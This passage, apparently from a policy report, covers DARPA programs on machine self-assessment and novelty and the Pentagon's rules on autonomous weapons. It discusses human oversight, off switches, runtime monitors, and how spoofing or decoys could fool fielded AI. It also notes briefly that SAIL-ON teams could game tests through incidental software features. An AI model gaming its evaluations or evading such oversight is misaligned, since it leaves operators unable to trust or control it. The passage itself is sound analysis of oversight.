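DARPA wanted CAML to help people choose a machine for a task and supervise it afterward. According to Avionics International, BAE Systems' MindfuL has two interfaces. One describes current conditions and expected performance during live use, and may recommend that the operator take over. The other lets people review and label past experiences, which improves later reports.

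A report before a mission leaves time to act. A commander who learns that a drone's recognizer is right only half the time in snow can send another drone, add a scout or postpone the flight. But the report covers only the conditions that somebody forecast. An alert during the mission can respond to the actual conditions, but it may come too late. If a novelty detector takes 14 seconds to raise the alarm and the operator needs ten more to look, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 670 meters in those 24 seconds.

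*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display that the company SoarTech built for pilots whose aircraft fights under software control. The pilot has other tasks but can take over at any time. In a virtual-reality headset, the display showed the software's estimate of whether the aircraft was winning or losing, the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and any upcoming hard turn. Pilots found the winning-or-losing indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute and would have to be reliable to be useful. The software also revised its estimates several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed that people could follow. The paper reports early feedback from pilots and does not measure whether they fought better with the display.

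The pilots' request matches a rule that Taylor takes from the researchers Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. The rule compares the machine's chance of success, the person's own chance, and the person's estimate of the machine's chance. A cue appears only if the person expects the machine to do better than they would when it would do worse, or the reverse. Suppose an operator gets 75 percent of vehicles right alone. If he thinks the recognizer is 80 percent accurate when it is really 90, the cue stays off, because he is already right to rely on it. If snow cuts the true figure to 50 percent and he still expects 80, the cue comes on. This avoids many needless warnings, but the system must estimate the operator's trust as well as its own competence. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada aim to detect poor calibration from the operator's behavior.

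No single way of showing uncertainty seems to suit everybody. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using a tool that estimated their earnings, found that how the tool showed uncertainty affected how much drivers trusted and relied on it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* cites earlier work in which delaying the AI's suggestion, or slowing the decision down, reduced reliance on wrong advice. Such delays are more practical for an analyst with an hour to decide than for an air defense crew.

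A designer can also help the operator without any estimate of confidence. Precise descriptions helped the participants in the puzzle experiment, probably because they knew which piece the instruction had asked for and could check the description against it. A recognizer could show the operator the part of the picture that led to the label "truck", along with the object's location and heading. An operator who knows that no trucks use that road could then catch a mistake that the recognizer had reported with 95 percent confidence.

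## Directive 3000.09 and the "governable" principle

The people who design and buy a recognizer mostly decide whether it shows its confidence, but the Pentagon leaves less to choice when software controls a weapon. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, sets rules for how such a system may fail, what must happen when an attack goes wrong and what the operators must be able to see. The department issued it on November 21, 2012, the year of the Defense Science Board's first report on autonomy, and replaced it with a longer version on January 25, 2023.

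The rules mostly concern predictable failure. A drone that always turns back when its time runs out fails predictably, and it needs only a clock to do so. That may satisfy a commander, but it falls well short of the Board's idea of a machine that can detect whether it is still inside its envelope of competence.

### Which version is in force

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats explained in 2016 that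 this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, and most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that seems to fit Patriot and Aegis. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still meet the rules on testing, interfaces and failure. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

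According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own announcement, described the core as unchanged. Michael Klare, in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023), thought the new version seemed designed to get autonomous weapons into service. Both can be right, since a clearer review is easier to get through even if its standards stay the same.

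On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the update came out. In late September, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The Washington Post, still described the January 2023 version in the present tense. That is weak evidence that no update had come out, since a news summary can be out of date and the department could have issued a new text without publicizing it. The clauses discussed below are from the 2023 version and may since have changed.

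### What the clauses require of the machine

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to attack a particular group of tanks, and limits it to 30 minutes and an area ten kilometers across. The table lists the rules that would apply if something went wrong.

| Subject | Rule in the 2023 version | Must the drone assess its own competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Designers minimize its probability and consequences | No, but doing so is one way to comply |
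| Testing | Realistic trials against opponents who adapt | Not mentioned |
| An attack that cannot go as intended | The drone stops or gets operator input | Yes, in part |
| Lost link | No separate rule | Not mentioned |
| Interfaces | Trained operators can understand them and see the system's status | No, but the display may include it |
| Changes after fielding | New tests, and monitoring for changed conditions | No, the service does the monitoring |

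The directive defines failure broadly, and its listed causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Designers must therefore plan for novelty, and they cannot excuse a wrong strike by saying the enemy's netting was new.

The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly rules out doing so by never firing. In the earlier example of a drone without a link, breaking off when in doubt cut wrong strikes from ten to four but gave up nine good targets. The directive would allow a drone designed either to break off or to continue if officials accepted the risk. It sets no numerical limit, although it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Designers can also reduce the consequences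 of a failure with a smaller warhead or a tighter area, neither of which depends on the drone's assessment of itself.

The testing clause calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The clause sets no number for "sufficient" and does not require testers to check calibration. A recognizer that reported 95 percent confidence in every answer could pass if it made few enough mistakes in the trials.

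For systems with AI, testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. This is the directive's main provision for surprise, and it relies on people to adapt the system between missions, as Ukrainians do when they retrain recognizers after the Russians repaint their trucks. DARPA's SAIL-ON aimed instead for a system that adapts on the spot, and such a weapon would fit the directive badly. After a weapon's first operational tests, its software must be checked for new operating states, and the Pentagon's test office can order extra trials of each one. A weapon that learned every day might keep producing new states.

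### Stopping, or asking first

The directive comes closest to requiring self-assessment in its clause on attacks that cannot go as planned. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Of these constraints, the 2012 version included only time.

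The limits on time and area are easy to apply, because the drone in the example can check its clock and position unless someone is spoofing its satellite signal. Environmental limits are harder. If the commander intended an attack in clear weather, the drone has to recognize fog. If the commander intended to hit tanks away from civilian traffic, the drone has to recognize that traffic, and recognizers can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

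Just Security offers a hard case for the directive's definitions. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive's glossary partly settles whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. A swarm that attacked any tank of the right model would be choosing targets the operator had never selected.

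To stop in time, though, the swarm would have to detect that the tanks below might not be the ones the operator chose, and tanks of one model look alike. The clause works when the drone can measure how far the situation has departed from the plan, but it doesn't help when the recognizer is confident and wrong. If the recognizer labels a farmer's truck as a tank with 95 percent confidence, and the drone is inside its area and within its 30 minutes, nothing triggers the stop.

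### When the link goes down

The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets if communications failed or degraded. They could engage only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause, but its definitions lead to much the same result. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A drone with a mode for picking new targets after losing contact is therefore an autonomous weapon and generally needs the senior review.

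The drone may therefore finish its dive on a tank that the operator has already chosen, as drones with terminal guidance do in Ukraine. If the attack no longer fits the commander's intentions, the drone must end it, because it cannot get operator input with the link down. The directive leaves what the drone does after that to its designers.

Both versions require the drone only to detect that the radio is dead, not to estimate whether its recognizer still works in the present conditions.

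Software settings can also determine whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American defense company Anduril. They can find and track targets by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Such a drone stays in the semi-autonomous category because its makers and users choose to leave that decision to an operator. A force under heavy jamming would have a strong reason to let the drone strike without one, but the directive forbids commanders to make that change without the required approval.

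### What operators see, and what happens after fielding

The directive requires interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions the person performs and which the system performs. Such an interface would have helped the officer in 2003 who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realizing that the batteries would then fire. Operators must also get "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

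"Status" most naturally means the current mode, the condition of the parts, the state of the link and the like. A designer could include a confidence score, but the clause does not require one. Operators and commanders learn the weapon's limits mainly from training. Another rule requires the services to teach them its capabilities and limitations, including how an adversary might affect these. Leaving the score optional is defensible, since people in the experiments with miscalibrated AI rarely recognized that its confidence was wrong. But training describes the limits known when the course was written, and a running confidence estimate could at least respond to current conditions.

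After a system is fielded, any change to it must be tested to ensure that critical safety features still work. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Before fielding, the reviewing officials must verify that somebody will watch for changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures.

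The directive makes the service that owns the weapon responsible for noticing changes in data inputs, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. A novelty detector on every drone could supply the evidence, but a monthly review of sampled video by an analyst would apparently also satisfy the directive. With only a monthly review, a drone could misidentify trucks in zebra stripes for weeks before anyone noticed.

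These rules apply only to weapon systems, so they seem not to cover software that picks out objects in drone video and recommends them to a person, as Project Maven does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Fakti.bg, citing The Washington Post, reports that AI made by Anthropic helped the US military find and strike almost 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds.

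### The "governable" principle

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles cover such software whether or not it counts as a weapon. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers on technology, proposed a set in October 2019. On February 21, 2020, the defense secretary adopted five principles, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The "governable" principle commits the department to designing AI that fulfills its intended functions while possessing "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It must also be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. The wording doesn't specify who does the detecting. On a strict reading the AI itself does, so it would need at least a runtime monitor, but on a loose reading an operator with a screen and an off switch would be enough. The advisers'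 draft provided for disengagement by people or by automatic means, which would have settled part of this question, but the adopted text dropped the phrase.

A system can meet the strict reading for some consequences. The monitor described earlier, which makes a drone brake before it crosses a boundary, detects and avoids one unintended consequence whatever the learned program does. No comparable monitor exists to catch a recognizer that labels a tank as a truck. To detect that mistake, the system would need a reliable estimate of its own competence, which current models lack in unfamiliar conditions.

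An off switch helps with failures that unfold slowly or repeat. An operator can recall a drone drifting off its route, or ground a dozen drones after one hits the wrong vehicle. But a drone that dives on a farmer's truck may show no unintended behavior until it strikes. To stop it, the operator would have to notice the mistake during the dive and still have a working link.

The "reliable" principle is closer to the idea of an envelope of competence. It requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within them throughout its life. However, people define those uses in advance, and the principle doesn't require the machine to recognize when it is operating outside them.

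### From memo to directive

The principles began in a defense secretary's memo, which carries less weight than a directive. A second memo in 2021 turned them into six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage "real-time monitoring", and an implementation plan followed in 2022. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 listed all five principles in its policy section. For weapons that use AI, it made consistency with the principles a condition of passing both senior reviews, and it assigned officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". The directive therefore gives "governable" more authority than any other policy has.

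A GAO report published on October 14, 2026 examined how far the department follows the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not know how its system will be monitored.

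Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, though people who build AI at the Pentagon understand that they matter. In 2023, the division that teaches the tenets had authority to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

The principles are probably still in effect. Neither NSPM-11 nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions them. NSPM-11 revoked a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, but the principles date from Trump's first term. Their place in the weapons directive is less secure, because an update could remove or rewrite the paragraph that lists them.

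### What changed in 2026

A Pentagon memo in January 2026 declared that the department would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reports. The following month, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, partly over the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said it refused that use because today's frontier models are not reliable enough. Under the directive, testers and then the three senior officials would judge whether a system was reliable enough, and the officials would need evidence about a particular weapon in particular conditions, whereas a supplier that withholds its model makes that judgment earlier and for every weapon.

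The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The directive already classes such weapons as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and it requires that operators be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. The out-of-the-loop problem makes it difficult for operators to intervene in time.

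NSPM-11 followed in June. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, linked it to the February dispute. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives commanders more certainty that a system will be available. It also means that only the government can decide to deactivate a system, so a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in a fielded model could not switch it off on its own authority. But if suppliers had an off switch, an enemy who took control of it could disable the system.

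The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Robustness means maintaining "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". This is nearly the same as the Pentagon's first demand, that AI behave acceptably in new situations. It goes further than the 2020 "reliable" principle, which calls for testing only within defined uses, and it is harder to verify because testers cannot draw a representative sample of conditions nobody intended.

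Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This overlaps considerably with "governable", and "corrective action" can include retraining as well as shutting down. But the definition does not mention detecting trouble before it has consequences. The White House's four definitions include the demand that a system cope with surprise, but none requires it to report its own limits.

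The memorandum told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The administration resisted similar language abroad. According to Fakti.bg, US and Russian diplomats at talks in Geneva in early September had two provisions removed from a draft UN agreement on autonomous weapons. One required the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and the other required a person to check certain targets that AI had identified. The deletions do not change any American rule.

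### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would supply drones and robots to all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team preparing it, Project Agincourt, aims to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7 and to have the command operating at a basic level by October 1, 2027.

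The president can create the command under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the annual defense bill was in doubt.

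The 2023 directive applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. Who would do the testing matters more. A Senate committee's version of the defense bill would create a similar robotics command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. That command would be responsible for getting drones to troops and would also help judge whether the drones were ready. The independent test office, meanwhile, has about half its former staff.

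### Speed and caution

Hegseth argues for moving faster because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors went ahead with little regard for human oversight. In this view, slow approval is itself dangerous. Under a memo on drone defenses that Hegseth signed on September 28, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

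An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose enemy drones cause three casualties a month at a base. A new defense would stop all the drones, but it has a flaw that injures one friendly soldier a month. Six months of testing would reveal the flaw. Testing first results in 18 casualties from enemy drones, while fielding the defense at once and testing it in the meantime results in six from the flaw. If testing lapses after fielding and the flaw lasts two years, the total is 24. Fielding first is the better choice only if somebody fixes the flaw within 18 months. Patriot is a discouraging precedent, since the Army knew from tests that the system misclassified aircraft and still went to war in 2003 without addressing the problem.

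The September memo bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when two services buy the same jammer. Whether a learning recognizer can be reviewed again depends on what counts as a material change. Under the directive, a change in the operating environment can call for new tests even if the software stays the same. A new type of enemy decoy is such a change.

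Project Agincourt's leaders have a reply to the charge of carelessness. "Evidence will decide outcomes," they wrote in an October letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts, and nobody would declare a system ready "on paper". This is better evidence than a contractor's marketing, and troops in combat meet conditions that testers would not have thought of. But competitions mostly reward success in common conditions. A drone that hits a friendly vehicle once in every 1,000 attacks has a 97 percent chance of completing a 30-attack competition without hitting one.

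Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) makes the most direct case for caution in a letter he wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. He credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist manipulation. He argues that a rushed update risks friendly fire and harm to civilians, and he questions whether anyone has analyzed those risks within the 90 days.

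Gallego also argues that American forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, which an ally might withdraw if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. He asked whether the department had assessed this danger. A spoofed signal or a convincing decoy could cause such an accident, and the weapon's confidence score might stay high.

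## How the military needs became DARPA program goals

Directive 3000.09 can require a weapon to stop when an attack no longer fits the plan, but the weapon can comply only if it has a recognizer that detects the mismatch. DARPA looked for researchers who could build one. In two weeks of early 2019, it announced three programs: Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML, January 31) on self-assessment, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD, February 6) on deception, and Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON, February 14) on novelty.

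### Programs matched to needs

DARPA had started related programs earlier and has started others since.

| Operational need | Program | Goal | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who trust too much or too little | Explainable AI | Models whose reasons a user can follow | Users' understanding, trust and results in experiments |
| Operators who trust too much or too little | CAML | Systems that describe their own competence | Coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability |
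| Conditions that change after training | Lifelong Learning Machines | Systems that keep learning in use without losing old skills | Gains and losses on old and new tasks |
| Testing that cannot cover every condition | Assured Autonomy | Safety evidence for learned controllers, kept current in operation | Size of system that proofs can handle, and the computing cost of monitoring |
| Software that is hard to verify | CLARA | Machine learning combined with logical reasoning | Working software that scales up and adapts to new data |
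| Situations nobody foresaw | Machine Common Sense | Systems that understand new situations | Question sets, and tests adapted from research on infants |
| Situations nobody foresaw | SAIL-ON | Systems that act well in novel situations | Detection of a change, and performance after it |
| Adversaries who deceive | GARD | Defenses against broad classes of attack | Performance under attack on a shared test bed |
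| Adversaries who deceive | SABER | A red team for AI used on the battlefield | Effect of attacks on systems close to fielding |

Lost communications have no row because CODE, which ended in 2019, had already taken up that need.

Of these programs, Explainable AI, which began in 2016, paid the most attention to people. David Gunning, who managed it, wrote with colleagues in a 2021 review that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved results only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Similarly, in the confidence experiments, accurate confidence figures often changed how people relied on a machine without making them right more often.

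DARPA launched Lifelong Learning Machines and Assured Autonomy in 2017, and their goals were in tension. When a drone keeps learning in the field, its earlier test results go out of date, but Assured Autonomy aimed to keep safety evidence valid through proofs before deployment and runtime monitoring afterward.

DARPA included both of the Pentagon's demands in its solicitation for *Machine Common Sense*, a program it announced in 2018. The agency asked for AI that would understand new situations and "monitor the reasonableness" of its own actions. Researchers tested some of the resulting systems on what infants know about objects, for example that a toy still exists when a screen hides it. A drone lacks this kind of knowledge if it follows a truck behind a barn and then locks on to a tractor that comes out the other side.

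GARD addressed deception because defenses built against one attack often failed against the next. SABER, which began in 2025, attacks AI systems rather than defending them, much as the Defense Science Board had proposed doing with red teams. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. CLARA is meant to help get AI into service. Machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption in critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

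### What CAML asked of a machine

DARPA introduced CAML by comparing people and machines to an athletic or military team, whose members rely on each other because they know what each can do. It wrote that autonomous systems could not tell their partners when a change in weather or lighting had cut their performance. Jiangying Zhou, the program manager, said CAML should help operators decide when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which machine to send.

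DARPA's solicitation, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, gives two more reasons. The agency called the usual ways of verifying a learning system "increasingly unrealistic for end users" because both the systems and their surroundings had become too complex. It also complained of a poor "economy of force", a military term for using no more strength on a task than it needs. If each of a dozen drones needs someone watching it all the time, the force uses as many people as it would with a dozen pilots. If the drones reported when they needed watching, one person could look after several.

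CAML grew out of both the limits of testing and the problem of misplaced trust, but it did not try to replace formal testing. Avionics International described the program as meant more to give operators insight than to help certify systems.

A CAML system was to store the conditions it had met in memory and sort its own behavior into general patterns, which DARPA called task strategies. DARPA's example for a self-driving car was the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The system would then use its memory and strategies to predict, in words a person could understand, how well it would perform. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the program was planned as three years of research and a final year of demonstrations on military platforms.

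### How CAML scored the statements

DARPA asked the research teams to specify measures of four things, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe in a paper on machine self-confidence. Applied to the vehicle recognizer, they come out like this:

- **Coverage** is whether the system has identified every condition that affects its competence. If both snow and netting hurt the recognizer and it has noticed only snow, its coverage is incomplete.
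- **Correctness** is whether it knows what each condition does to it.
- **Fidelity** is whether the level of performance it predicts is the level it reaches.
- **Reliability** is whether it keeps to the level it has stated.

The best published numbers are for MindfuL, the BAE Systems software. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, tested it on a neural network that estimates how far a simulated self-driving car is from obstacles. An obstacle within 8 meters required a maneuver. The 80,000 simulated images included rain, snow, dusk and night, and the network trained on half of them.

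In the program's second year, the software identified more than 95 percent of the conditions that controlled the network's competence. It correctly predicted which strategy the network would use, meaning which pattern of activity the image would set off inside it, 90 percent of the time. It scored 100 percent on the easier task of predicting the likely mix of strategies. Fidelity was 80 percent for a summary over a few combinations of conditions and 99 percent when the software used everything it had learned about the conditions. Planer and Sierchio define reliability but give no score for it. Their example of a reliability requirement is that the network must detect 99 percent of obstacles in time when it is sunny.

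The fidelity figures are hard to interpret. They are based on the Brier score, in which zero is best, and the paper does not explain how the score was converted to a percentage. If Planer and Sierchio subtracted it from 100 percent, a system that reported a 50 percent chance of success for every image would get 75, so 80 would be a modest score. How good the 99 is depends on how often the network succeeded. If it was right 99 percent of the time, software that reported 99 percent for every image would also get 99 without distinguishing good images from bad ones.

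These are also a developer's own results on simulated pictures, and the paper describes no trial with a condition missing from the 80,000 images. They are decent evidence that software can learn where a network does badly among conditions it has seen, but little evidence of how the software would handle a new condition, such as the first tank under a camouflage net.

Israelsen and colleagues explain why unfamiliar conditions are a deeper problem for systems that predict their own success by simulation. In their running example, a delivery truck has to get through a road network while pursuers chase it. The truck estimates its chances by simulating the trip many times, and the simulated pursuers always give chase. If fuel becomes expensive and the real pursuers start waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from, the truck's stated confidence doesn't change, because its simulations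 haven't changed. One remedy is for the truck to check how improbable recent events are under its own model and recalculate when they become too improbable, though it can do this only after running into some odd behavior.

The biggest gap between CAML's purpose and its tests is that the tests didn't measure how operators perceived the machine. DARPA justified the program by the need for trust between operators and machines, but in the solicitation text reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, it proposed to evaluate the accuracy of what the machine communicated, "not the human-perception of the machine's competence". Checking accuracy first is sensible, since an operator can do little with a false report. But a system could pass all four measures and still leave its operators no better off, as happened when people predicting incomes from census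 data were given accurate confidence figures.

CAML also relies on a person being there to receive its statements. Planer and Sierchio's software can send its suggestion directly to the learning system when failure looks likely, and a drone that has lost its link to its operator would need this capability.

### Eight levels of novelty

Ted Senator, who managed SAIL-ON, explained the program's goal with a chess game in which the board grows partway through or the rooks start to move like bishops. DARPA quoted him as saying that an AI system must then recognize that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response and finally update its model of the world.

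Self-driving cars learned to handle rare events from tens of millions of miles on public roads. He argued that nobody could collect equivalent data for military vehicles driving off-road in hostile territory, let alone for aircraft and ships. A military system that had to retrain before it could handle a rare event would therefore never have enough data.

DARPA's solicitation *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defined novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Under this definition, whether something is novel depends on what a system already assumes. A missile that flies 51 kilometers is novel to a system whose model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 kilometers, but not to one that has seen the missile before. Researchers call a change like this, which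 hardly matters, a nuisance novelty.

DARPA wanted a hierarchy that sorted novelties by type regardless of subject, so that a change in a board game and a change in an air battle could count as the same type. A working group within the program developed its eight levels, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, most of them at Navy laboratories, applied the levels to a simulated air strike in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition store protected by two missile launchers.

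| Level | What changes | Example in the air strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | A civilian town, which the jet must not hit, stands nearby |
| 2. Agents | Things that pursue goals | The launchers' missiles fly farther |
| 3. Actions | What another agent can do | A launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher stands in more difficult terrain |
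| 5. Interactions | How things affect each other over time | A sensor feeds the jet false data |
| 6. Rules | Limits on everybody | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| 7. Goals | What other agents want | A launcher stops guarding the store and hunts the jet |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent caused | An enemy fighter appears in the middle of the mission |

Some entries are debatable. An enemy fighter doesn't appear without somebody sending it, and Chadwick and colleagues concede that some novelties fit more than one level. They also point out that a change at a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect or handle, which undercuts one of DARPA's hopes, a theory of novelty whose measures would match the difficulty imposed on an AI system. The levels are more useful as a checklist. For example, a test with longer-range, faster and more numerous missiles covers only one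 of the eight levels.

### Changing the rules in secret

In its solicitation, DARPA objected that in most earlier research, the people who built a solution also invented the novelty used to test it. SAIL-ON therefore had one group of teams write software that generated changes and another build the AI systems that had to handle them. An organization that applied for both jobs had to explain how its own system would gain no advantage.

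Monopoly was one of the test domains. Mayank Kejriwal's group at the University of Southern California built the simulator, and Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how a test ran:

1. The evaluators kept a library of about 45 to 50 changes and released only small samples of it to the teams.
2. They ran each team's player beforehand to make sure that it would not simply crash.
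3. The player then played a series of games, for example 40, against three programmed opponents.
4. The first games, for example nine, followed the normal rules. From the tenth game on, the evaluators applied one change to every game. The teams did not know the starting point, and it varied.
5. The player sent a signal when it was confident that something had changed.
6. The evaluators compared the share of games it won before and after the change, and looked separately at the last games, by which time it should have adapted as far as it could.

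Small changes to Monopoly can matter a great deal. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue, and a player must own both before building on either. If Boardwalk turns lime green, it becomes its own color set and its owner can build at once. If both turn lime green, play is unaffected. If a third die is added, a player on Park Place can no longer reach Boardwalk on the next roll, because Boardwalk is two spaces away and the smallest possible total is three. A player that understands these consequences can take advantage of them.

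A biased die is much harder to detect than a new color. Suppose a die lands on six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. In 100 rolls, it will show 25 sixes on average, compared with about 17 for a fair die. If the player reports a die as biased when it sees at least 26 sixes, it will wrongly report a fair die about 1 percent of the time, but it will also miss the biased one more than half the time.

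Kejriwal and Thomas write that, despite the secrecy, the evaluation needed "an element of good faith", because a team could have programmed its player to spot a change from incidental features of the software. DARPA had preferred generators that produced unpredictable situations over ones that picked from a long list. A library of 50 changes seems closer to a list, although the evaluators could vary a change from game to game, for example by drawing the number of dice at random.

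### How the Monopoly players did

The strongest player in one evaluation came from Arizona State and Tufts universities. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report the independent evaluators' figures in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Each trial had 100 games, with one change introduced at some point. The evaluators graded the changes as easy, medium or hard. A detection counted only if the player had raised no earlier false alarm.

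| Change | Trials in which the player detected it | Games won after it | Games won by the best rival team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 percent | 64 percent |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40 percent | 71 percent | 58 percent |
| New kinds of object or action, medium | 47 percent | 65 percent | 62 percent |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48 percent | 29 percent | 43 percent |
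| Changed attributes, such as rents, easy | 90 percent | 70 percent | 62 percent |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90 percent | 94 percent | 69 percent |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75 percent | 62 percent | 46 percent |
| Rearranged board or color sets, easy | 52 percent | 75 percent | 58 percent |
| Rearranged board or color sets, medium | 32 percent | 78 percent | 51 percent |
| Rearranged board or color sets, hard | 32 percent | 82 percent | 68 percent |

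The player won about 70 percent of its games, averaged over the nine kinds of change, compared with 76 percent under normal rules. Four equally good players would win 25 percent each. The player coped well on the whole, but the hard new objects and actions lowered its win rate almost to 25 percent.

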